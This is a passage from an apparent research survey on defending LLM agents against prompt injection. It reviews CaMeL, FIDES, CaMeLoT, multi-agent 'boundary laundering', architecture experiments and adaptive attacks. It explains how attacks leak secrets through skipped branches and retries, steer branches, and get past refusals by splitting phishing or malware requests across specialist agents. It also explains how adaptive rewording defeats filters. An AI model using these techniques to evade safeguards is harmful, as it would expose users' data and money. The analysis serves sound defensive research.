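Another flaw is that the interpreter can miss information revealed by lines the program skips. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a bank balance is above some threshold. The program starts with two public variables, *low* and *rich*, both set to true. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets *low* to false. Then, if *low* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. At the end, *rich* is true exactly when the balance is above the threshold. In that case, the program skips the line that changes *rich*, so the interpreter never marks *rich* as secret, and a later line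 can use its value to decide whether to email the attacker. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

CaMeL also reruns programs that fail, using a loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

Debenedetti and colleagues called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. FIDES has a formal result, but it covers only direct copying of secrets, not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a guarantee that also covered such inferences would in effect forbid the agent to write anything public after reading anything secret.

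Garby and colleagues try to do better by building a small programming language for agents and using a proof checker to verify both its rules for labels and its interpreter. Their main theorem is a form of noninterference, the property that secret inputs have no effect on what an observer without access can see. The theorem makes an exception for programs that fail to finish. An observer may learn something if two secrets lead to different chances of finishing, but the distributions of visible outcomes differ by at most the average of the two failure probabilities. For example, if a program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, the distributions differ by at most 3 percentage points.

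The agent debugs its program in a simulated environment before running it on real data, to avoid the leaks that CaMeL's retries can cause. The theorem still depends on developers labeling the sources correctly and putting checks on the sensitive tools.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

Some legitimate tasks look like attacks. An employee might tell the agent to pay a supplier as set out in the supplier's letter, which requires the agent to follow instructions in outside text. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have this form, and FIDES blocks most of them. Costa and colleagues reasonably count these blocks as the system working as intended, but they leave the employee's task undone.

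Garby and colleagues propose endorsement, an explicit statement in the program that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. The planning model writes the endorsements before it receives any outside data, and a reviewer can find them by searching the program. Endorsement is fairly safe when the value comes from a short list. With eight permitted categories, an attacker controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but free text such as a letter with payment instructions has no such limit.

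Only two attacks succeeded in tests of this agent, and both were of this kind. The user told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing endorsement blocked the attack but also made the legitimate task impossible. The CaMeL paper had already described the same case and placed it outside its threat model.

The planning model can make the system less secure through the program it writes. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs of CaMeL without policies, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and used the file's text to select the branch. Whoever wrote the file could therefore call any tool, even though the two models were still separate. Training the planning model not to write such programs would help, so its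 behaviour still matters, although the design was meant to make it irrelevant.

The shop can't tell from a label whether a trusted supplier's message is wise to follow, but it can check who sent it. Costa and colleagues mention that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses, so a policy could accept payment instructions only from a few known suppliers. The shop would then be exposed only if an attacker took over a supplier's account.

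### False content that breaks no rule

An attacker may only want to change what the agent reports. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One of the emails contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent then uses the correct tool and recipient but sends the wrong text. A policy that required trusted text would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from sending any summary of outside email.

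A manager at the shop might ask for a weekly digest of complaints, and a dishonest supplier could plant text that makes the quarantined model leave out reports of a faulty heater. The attack wouldn't leak secrets or move money, but the shop would keep selling the heater.

Outside text can also determine which of the plan's allowed actions the agent takes. Suppose the program refunds the original card if an email reports a damaged parcel, and otherwise sends an apology. A customer who lies about the damage gets the refund, even though every argument in the refund call comes from the shop's own records. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a breach of the agent's control flow. An interpreter can carry the email's label into the branch, so that a strict policy would refuse the refund. But the policy would then refuse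 most of the shop's refunds, because most depend on what a customer wrote.

Hiding text from the planning model can lead to a bad decision even without an attacker. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planning model the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions in variables. The model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The change broke no policy, and AgentDojo scored it as a success.

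### When protected agents pass messages to each other

The guarantee for one agent doesn't extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including CaMeL co-designer Shumailov, studied systems in which a parent agent calls other agents as if they were tools. Each child agent treats the parent's message as its user's request. A CaMeL agent trusts its user, so a CaMeL child trusts anything the parent pastes into the message.

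A demonstration of the problem used three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. An orchestrator delegates work to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

The first two agents work as designed. Their planning models never see the database's contents, and their programs are the same with or without the attack. But the orchestrator's program inserts the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model reads the message, which appears to contain a request from its user, and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

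The test used CaMeL without policies, so it covers only CaMeL's protection against added tool calls. A policy in the notification agent requiring the recipient to come from the user probably wouldn't have helped, because the attacker's address arrived in text the agent treated as the user's. A check on the orchestrator's outgoing message could have helped, and the paper's fix is based on one.

The weakness is also provably general. Nearly any useful agent must be able to pass the result of one call into another. In every system of two or more agents with this ability, if some tool returns untrusted data, there is a user request that lets the data shape another agent's plan. The proof does not establish that such requests are common.

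To see how often attacks succeed in practice, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each of five models in three configurations.

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent runs CaMeL | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
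| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The repair closes a small gap. Rates of 0.5% and 0.4% come to about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, although all of them used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so the benchmark can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale testing. The benchmark's attacks were written for single agents, so a more informative test would compare the original and repaired versions against an attacker who deliberately uses boundary laundering.

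The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One part contains instructions, which the child's planning model reads. The other contains data, which the child's program can use but its planning model never reads. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it passes the labels to the child so that the child's policies can still use them. In the job-applicant example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the enclosed text to Julie, and would include the summary as data.

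On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the two drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the agent had to finish its plan before seeing the data, and better models seem to be better at anticipating what the data will contain. Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself, so a builder who already uses it has little reason to skip the repair.

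Multi-CaMeL still uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same flaw with skipped lines. The argument for its security also relies on a strict hierarchy in which each agent has one parent. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need a different proof.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call when the program makes it, which can be too late. For example, the shop's program might email the customer that a refund is on its way before trying to pay it. If the policy then blocks the payment, the customer has already received a false promise. CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every complaint the agent opens must eventually be closed or passed to a person".

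CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of states and the possible moves between them, and marks which values come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a program that searches every path through such a diagram, then tests it against rules in temporal logic. The shop's rule about complaints would look like this:

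AG(open_complaint ⇒ AF(close_complaint ∨ escalate_complaint))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "sooner or later on every path". If some path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the planning model uses it to rewrite the program. In the refund example, CaMeLoT could detect that the account number comes from the quarantined model and reject the plan before the agent fetched the email.

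Some facts, such as who may read a particular file, are available only while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues could reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies as advance checks in CaMeLoT and left the other six to CaMeL. They then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the remaining 75 tasks, and most of the disagreements came from facts that CaMeLoT couldn't know in advance.

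In a separate test, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result confirms that CaMeLoT can enforce more kinds of rules than CaMeL but doesn't show how often those rules would prevent harm.

CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans, because it treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted and ignores the conditions that decide which branch runs. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a false alarm often leads to just one more round of planning. That seems fair when a safe alternative plan exists, but asking for another plan won't help the employee whose supplier has put the payment details in a letter.

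### Use in products

It is unclear whether any widely used agent product has adopted a design of this kind. SC Media carried a claim that no mainstream harness had done so, but it came from a single vendor, and products change quickly. Developers can try CaMeL, whose code is public, and FIDES, for which Microsoft has published a tutorial. Nikolaou and colleagues report that Amazon recently added support for a related idea, temporal policies, to a commercial service, though they couldn't tell how Amazon's guardrails for language models use these policies.

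## Experiments that change an agent's structure and keep the model fixed

Researchers have compared agents with different structures but the same model several times since 2025, and some of the differences in security are large. But these differences vary with the model, the task and the prompts that come with each design, so they support few general rules about which structure is safest.

### One agent against several

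In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built 13 versions of an agent system and tested them in a web browser, on a desktop computer and in a sandbox for writing code. The attacker is a malicious user who asks for something harmful, such as a phishing email or ransomware. This user doesn't plant text or tamper with any component, so the harm happens unless a model in the system refuses or fails at the task. None of the versions includes a separate monitor or filter.

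The 13 versions differ in how they divide the work:

- One version is a single agent with all the tools.
- Three versions pair an orchestrator, which plans, with one executor, which acts. The orchestrator hands over a general goal, a detailed list of actions, or one action at a time.
- Three versions have an orchestrator directing two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools.
- Two versions have four specialists and no orchestrator. In the chain, the specialists work in a fixed order. In the mesh, any agent can delegate to any other.
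- Four versions give more memory to a system of four specialists.

The harmful requests and the scoring rules stay the same. Hagag and colleagues sort each result into one of four outcomes. The system may refuse while planning, or an agent may refuse after receiving the work. If no refusal comes in time, the system may take some harmful action without finishing, or it may complete the harmful task. They also run harmless tasks to measure utility.

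The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Version | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Browser: utility | Code: harmful tasks completed | Desktop: harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, general goal | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
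| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The 12 multi-agent versions each ran in all three environments, and they completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of the 36 comparisons. No structure was best in every environment. For example, the chain was much worse than the mesh on code, but an orchestrator with specialists was the worst arrangement in the browser.

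### Which differences are larger than chance

Some of these percentages rest on very few tasks. A simple way to check a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is to calculate its standard error:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. The true difference lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured difference roughly 95% of the time.

In the browser, the single agent completed 10 of 100 harmful tasks and the version with two specialists completed 38. This difference of 28 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the true figure is probably between 17 and 39.

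On the desktop, the single agent completed 2 of 44 harmful tasks and the version with four specialists completed 4. The difference is 4.5 percentage points, give or take 10.5, so the true difference could easily be zero or negative. This method is rough for such small counts, and it ignores that both versions faced the same tasks. Comparing the results task by task wouldn't give much stronger evidence. The clearest pattern these totals allow is that two tasks changed from safe to harmful and none changed back. If the two versions were equally safe, two changes would still go in the same direction half the time.

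The chain's result on code is also clear, at 68 of 160 tasks against 15. In the browser, the mesh completed 7 tasks, which is clearly fewer than the 31 for an orchestrator with four specialists but too close to the single agent's 10 to show a difference.

Hagag and colleagues' data show that adding specialists made the browser system more vulnerable, but don't support their conclusion that it also became more capable. Utility rose from 92.9% to 95.2% with two specialists, which is a difference of one task (40 of 42 harmless tasks completed instead of 39). They are still right to warn that a builder who tested the new structure only on harmless tasks would have seen nothing wrong.

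Scoring errors add some uncertainty. Language models judged the outcomes, and two researchers checked the cases an automated pass flagged. They also examined a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with the recorded result in 7% of them. They corrected the errors they found, but the unexamined logs probably contain more. Errors at that rate could explain a gap of two or three tasks, but they couldn't plausibly explain the gap between 10 and 38.

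### Why splitting the work might weaken refusals

The proposed explanation is that no specialist sees enough of the request to recognise it as harmful. In the versions with an orchestrator, each specialist starts with an empty context every time and reads only the orchestrator's latest instruction.

In one example, the request was to pose as a vendor and email a company manager, mentioning an upcoming meeting, so that the manager would reveal project details. The single agent recognised this as phishing and refused. The orchestrator with four specialists completed it in four steps. It told one specialist to enter the address, the subject and the message in turn, and another to click "Send". Typing an address into a box is harmless in itself, and neither specialist objected.

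The shop could create the same problem by splitting its customer-service agent into separate agents. If one agent reads a suspicious email and tells another to refund order 4417, the second has no basis for treating the instruction as suspicious.

This explanation fits the specialists' behaviour in the browser, where they refused only 2% of requests in the two-specialist version. But it doesn't explain why refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% with a single agent to 40% with two specialists, since the orchestrator receives the whole request. Hagag and colleagues say that orchestrators divide up tasks without assessing their safety, but that can't be true of orchestrators in general, because those with a single executor refused 82% to 94% of the same requests.

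The versions with specialists made the orchestrator more willing, possibly because the tools were divided or because the prompt tells the orchestrator to pick a specialist and give it a specific instruction in a fixed format. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the prompt as similar as possible while changing which agent holds the tools.

Another useful test would be to show every specialist the user's original request. One of the memory versions is similar to this, because all its agents can see the actions and reasoning so far. It completed 33% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 31% without shared memory, and the specialists still refused only 2%. This is some evidence against the explanation, although the shared history may not have included the user's own words.

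In the coding environment, the fragments often looked harmful. With three specialists, refusals at the planning stage fell from 84.4% to 13.8%, but a later agent refused in another 38.8% of cases. These later refusals stopped many of the tasks the orchestrator had accepted, but the completion rate was still higher than the single agent's.

The chain passed work from a designer to a coder, a reviewer and a tester, and refused only 8.1% of requests at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this order resembles ordinary engineering, so a request for malware looks like a normal specification when it reaches the later agents. They think the mesh did better in the browser because its agents could see the full goal.

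### What a stronger model changes

The same experiments provide strong evidence that the model matters. When Hagag and colleagues split the roles for GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, it completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks. It completed none of the harmful code tasks under any division of roles, and only 2 of 160 in the chain, the structure that had done so badly with GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the browser tasks.

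Other models did much worse. Adding two specialists raised Qwen3-VL's rate from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B's from 27% to 42%. The same change in structure was therefore dangerous with these models but made little measurable difference to completed tasks with another. When a malicious user makes harmful requests, a better-trained model can apparently compensate for a structure that weakens refusals.

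As a single agent, GPT-5.4 took at least one harmful action in 3 of 100 browser tasks and finished none of those 3. When an orchestrator gave one executor a detailed plan, the system took a harmful action in 28 tasks and finished 3 of them. The difference of 25 percentage points, give or take 9, is well beyond chance. An unfinished task can still do harm if the agent makes a payment before it stops, whereas an unsent phishing email harms nobody.

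A low attack success rate on the desktop tasks may only mean that the agent is bad at using a desktop. As a single agent, GPT-4o completed 2 of the 44 harmful tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 5, but GPT-4o also completed only 2% of the harmless tasks, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4. The effect of structure on GPT-5.4 is unclear on these tasks. It completed 7 harmful tasks with one executor and 3 with four specialists, and neither number differs reliably from 5.

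### Comparing eight kinds of agent

*AGENT-FENCE* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing kinds of agent, all running Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The agents answered 91 research questions over several turns while attackers tried to influence them through messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs or memory. The attacks fell into 14 classes, but not every class applied to every agent.

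Puppala and colleagues measured how often an attack caused a "security break". Security breaks include using a forbidden tool, obeying someone without authority, storing an attacker's instruction in memory, and giving a wrong answer because of planted content. The average rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT.

A gap of 22 percentage points on one model is evidence that the software around the model matters, but it doesn't identify which part of the software matters. Puppala and colleagues standardised the tasks, tools and budgets where they could, but kept the differences in tool access, retries and delegation built into each agent. They attribute the higher rates to broad tool access, generous retry budgets and weak separation between planning, memory and tools. Their explanation is plausible, but AutoGPT and LangGraph differ in too many ways for the comparison to test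 it.

Their smaller experiments are more informative because they loosened one setting at a time. Permissive settings raised the success rate of attacks through code execution from 0.22 to 0.49, and of attacks through delegation from 0.18 to 0.46. The rate for "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the victim's bills, rose from 0.58 to 0.81. It rose by less than 0.10 for attacks that poisoned retrieved documents or manipulated the agent's plan. Builders can seemingly reduce some risks by tightening limits, while others seem to depend on how the agent handles what it reads.

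Some of the numbers Puppala and colleagues report are inconsistent, which makes the exact ranking hard to trust. They put the average success of direct prompt injection below 0.20, but their exposure table marks all eight agents as breaking at least 30% of the time. For attacks that confuse an agent about who has authority, they report an average of 0.54, but the table marks only one agent as breaking that often.

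### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

Builders also decide how an agent connects to its tools. With function calling, the developer sends the model a description of each tool, including its name and the values it needs. The model replies with a tool name and values in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the harness runs the tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for making these connections. Separate programs called servers provide the tools. A client inside the agent retrieves a list of what each server offers and forwards the model's calls. The model still must produce a structured request, so MCP mostly changes where the tools run and how the agent discovers them. With function calling, the shop could write the refund tool into the agent's own code, or it could use MCP to connect to a server run by the payment company.

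*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared function calling with MCP in 3,250 attack scenarios with seven models, using the default settings from official documentation. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time against function calling and 62.59% against MCP, but attacks aimed at the model succeeded more often against MCP.

| Kind of attack | Function calling | MCP |
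|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the model, such as prompt injection | 59% | 68.28% |
| Aimed at the surrounding software, such as altered tool calls | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

Gasmi and colleagues argue that MCP's separate servers make tools harder to tamper with, but that its richer exchange of context gives attackers more ways to influence the model. Function calling keeps tool definitions, reasoning and execution close together, so someone who alters a call can affect all three.

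The overall figures are almost exactly the plain average of the two kinds of attack, so the ranking depends on giving them equal weight. Let w be the share of attacks aimed at the model. The two approaches do equally badly when

59w + 87.98(1 − w) = 68.28w + 57(1 − w),

which gives w ≈ 0.77. If more than about 77% of attacks target the model, MCP comes out worse. That probably describes the shop's agent, since a stranger who can only send email has no way to intercept its calls to the payment service. Someone worried about a compromised network or supplier would put more weight on the software attacks.

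The implementation of function calling also matters. Gasmi and colleagues tested it on two cloud services, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS. Azure's version gave no access to the system role, the part of the input reserved for the developer's instructions. Attacks on the model succeeded less often on Azure than on AWS (55.42% against 63%), but attacks on the software succeeded more often (92.27% against 84.76%). These gaps are nearly as large as the 9-point gap between function calling and MCP for attacks on the model.

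Gasmi and colleagues' figures for attacks of different complexity are also inconsistent. For simple attacks, they report success rates of 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP in one place, but 45.3% and 38.7% in another, so MCP's rate is higher in the first set and lower in the second.

Their results for chained attacks are harder to explain. A chained attack moves through several parts of the system, and by their definition each stage must succeed before the next can begin. A five-stage attack therefore can't succeed more often than its first stage. Yet on Azure, success with function calling rose from 35% for one stage to 95% for five. Perhaps the longer attacks began with an easier stage, or the judge counted success at any stage. In the second case, five independent attempts that each work 35% of the time would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88% of cases. Until the discrepancy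 is explained, the rates of 91% to 96% for the longest chains are weak evidence about either approach.

### Attack type is not structure

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for architecture in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, where they call pipeline structure "the dominant variable". They built one ten-agent pipeline, ran it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and attacked it in four ways. Success varied more between the attacks than between the models.

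| Attack | Success rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| Planting instructions in retrieved content | 0.61–0.72 |
| Giving the orchestrator false results or verdicts | 0.79–0.83 |
| Convincing the agents that the task is finished | 0.81–0.86 |
| Replacing an agent with one the attacker controls | 0.76–0.78 |

The conclusion doesn't follow, because all the attacks were run against the same pipeline. Their success rates show where that pipeline is weak, but not whether a different one would be safer. To support the conclusion, Bappy and colleagues would have had to change the pipeline, for example by adding a check between two agents, and compare the effect with that of changing the model.

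The attacks are also judged by different criteria. A planted instruction counts as successful if it passes through at least two handovers without being flagged, while an attempt to end the task early counts as successful if the agents follow less than half of the plan. These definitions may account for part of the variation between attacks.

Bappy and colleagues say that scores differed by 0.25 between attacks for any single model but by at most 0.07 between models, a roughly fourfold ratio. Both figures are inconsistent with the ranges they report. For planted instructions, the models scored from 0.61 to 0.72, a spread of 0.11. The model that scored 0.72 could have scored at most 0.86 on any other attack, a gap of 0.14. They also report 1,080 attack runs, but 20 tasks, three variants, four attacks and three models make 720.

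They also offer a formal argument, but it assumes its conclusion. They write the probability of success as the chance that a message breaks a rule at a boundary between agents, and infer that changing the model can't affect this probability because the model doesn't appear in the formula. But the model writes the messages, so it affects how often they break a rule.

Their case is better for the attack that replaces an agent. If the pipeline identifies agents only by their position, the next agent cannot reliably detect that an impostor sent the message, however well trained its model is, so the pipeline needs a way to verify the sender. This is a good argument for that particular check, whatever the measured rates were.

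### A new structure brings new prompts

Researchers who change an agent's structure usually change other things with it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and through three harnesses, and scored 60,112 responses for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. The experiment is useful here for its method, although it did not test attacks. Gringras points out that each harness includes its own internal prompts, so any measured effect comes from the structure and prompts together.

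Two of the harnesses, a multi-agent one and one that alternates reasoning with tool use, changed the average score by less than a percentage point. The third, a map-reduce harness that splits a question among several workers, lowered it by 7.3 points. (A security pattern for reading untrusted documents is also called map-reduce, but this harness had a different purpose.) Splitting the question usually removed its multiple-choice options, so the workers answered it as an open question. A final model, which was given the options, then turned their answers into a choice. At least part of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from the change in how the question was asked.

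The same caution applies to Hagag and colleagues' browser results. A system with specialists also differs from a single agent in its orchestrator prompt, output formats and division of tools. The experiment shows convincingly that the two-specialist system they tested was more dangerous with GPT-4o, but other two-specialist systems might not be.

Averages can also hide large effects. In Gringras's data, the choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But on the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Such opposite effects largely cancel out in an average, so the average may not show how a harness will affect the particular model a builder uses.

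### What the results show about complexity

Security advice often treats complexity as a risk in itself, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of keeping designs small and simple. The experiments give some support to this principle, but the effect of complexity depends on what makes the system more complex.

The number of agents poorly predicts how many harmful tasks a system completes. In the browser, GPT-4o under an orchestrator completed 3% to 5% of harmful tasks with two agents, 38% with three, 27% with four and 31% with five. The mesh, which also had four agents, completed 7%. On code, the rate fell from 25.6% to 17.5% as the number of specialists increased from two to four, but that decline could be due to chance.

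Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a system of six agents. Injections through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for injections through tool outputs, which confirms that attackers can use messages between agents. The experiment had no single-agent version, so it can't show whether six agents are riskier than one. Both figures are worst cases, because the paper reports the highest rate among three models for each attack.

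How a system divides roles seems to matter more than how many agents it has. Each browser specialist had its own tools, while several of the coding specialists could run Python. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this overlap made the coding system safer as they added specialists, but they didn't test its effect separately.

Hagag and colleagues tested only malicious users, whereas separating untrusted input from powerful tools is meant to stop third parties who plant instructions. These results are therefore not an argument against that separation, though it can make malicious users harder to detect. If the shop keeps customers' emails away from its refund agent, a planted instruction can't reach the agent, but neither can details that would make a dishonest request look suspicious.

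The effect of memory similarly depends on the attacker. Hagag and colleagues use "memory" to mean what agents can see of their own or each other's work during a task. With GPT-4o, they compared private memory with two more open arrangements, and none of the changes in the rate of completed harmful tasks is clearly larger than chance would produce. The largest was on code tasks with an orchestrator, where the rate was 17.5% with private memory and 23.8% with shared memory.

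Puppala and colleagues studied memory that persists across turns and attackers who plant content. When they stopped two of their agents from saving to memory, breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%. This makes sense, since an agent that can't save a planted instruction has fewer chances to act on it later. But 35% was the largest reduction, and two agents are a small sample. Switching memory off would also make it harder for the shop's agent to handle a complaint that takes several days.

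A longer loop gives an agent more chances to read hostile text and act on it. Puppala and colleagues report that removing retries significantly reduced denial-of-wallet attacks, but they give no figure. The result is almost true by definition, because limiting an agent's retries also limits its spending.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied how far into an agent's loop the attack appears. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Rashidi planted an instruction in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call, with 20 scenarios for each position.

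| Position of the planted text | Agent obeyed | Agent read it but didn't obey | Agent finished before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The success rate fell from 60% to 0%, mostly because agents finished before reaching the text. Every scenario needed only three tool calls, so the fourth and fifth positions came after the normal task had ended. Among the agents that read the text, 12 of 18 obeyed it at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Agents may obey less often at later positions, but the samples are too small to tell.

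Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool's output would have covered 67% of the successful attacks. That proportion reflects the short tasks in the experiment. An agent working through 50 documents would reach text planted much later in the task, and an attacker who knew that only the first result was checked would put the attack in the second.

In the same scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the instructions, partly because it resisted them and partly because it called fewer tools. An agent that calls fewer tools also reads less, so its attack success rate needs to be compared with how much of its work it completes.

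Rashidi also varied the maximum number of turns, which is the most direct test here of loop length. The paper's abstract describes the attack success rate as stable with limits of three, five and seven turns, but its overview of the four studies gives a rate of 10% with three turns and 65% with five or seven, for text planted in the first tool's output. If the overview is right, the three-turn limit blocked most attacks, possibly by stopping the agent before it could carry out the planted instruction. The same limit could also stop an agent before it finished the user's task.

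## Experiments that add protections to an agent

Researchers who test added protections measure utility as well as attack success, because a protection can stop attacks just by keeping the agent from doing much. Many of them use AgentDojo, whose scores are easy to misread.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo gives an agent working tools in four simulated settings: a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with email and a calendar. Each test pairs a legitimate task with an attacker's goal and plants an instruction in something the agent will read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks how many appointments there are on 15 May, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email a security code to an outside address. The benchmark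 checks separately whether the agent answered the question and whether it sent the code.

*AgentDojo* (2024) reported three scores for each model. These are some of the results for models of that time, without added protections:

| Model | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
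| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Command-R+ had the lowest attack success rate, but it completed only a quarter of the legitimate tasks. Claude 3 Opus gives better evidence of resistance, because it was about as useful as GPT-4o and followed far fewer planted instructions.

The scoring can understate an agent's utility under attack and overstate how often attacks succeed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could complete the task. Garby and colleagues point to an attack on the travel agent that counts as successful if the agent merely quotes a hotel review word for word.

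### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

An attacker can usually try more than once, and sending the shop's agent 200 emails costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The formula can overstate the risk because real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The model probably resists some attacks reliably and others hardly at all, so repeating an attack it reliably resists gains the attacker little. A 63% success rate is still far too high for an agent that can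 move money.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is a text written before the test and never changed, while an adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing whether it worked. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of those defences.

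Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated this kind of test. A language model rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds, knowing only how often earlier versions succeeded. Ma and colleagues tried ten defences on five models. These are some of the attack success rates on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filters incoming text) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
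| DataFilter (filters incoming text) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filters incoming text) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (restricts tool calls to a plan, with a model as judge) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard would have seemed perfect to a builder who tested it only with the fixed attack. It also removed so much harmless text that the agents lost a quarter to a half of their utility.

Defences that restrict actions did better. CaMeL and ROPE both check a record of where data came from, which rewording an attack doesn't change. CaMeL, which also separates planning from untrusted text, was the most effective overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. ROPE reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points, but that result needs independent confirmation because several of the researchers who tested ROPE also designed it.

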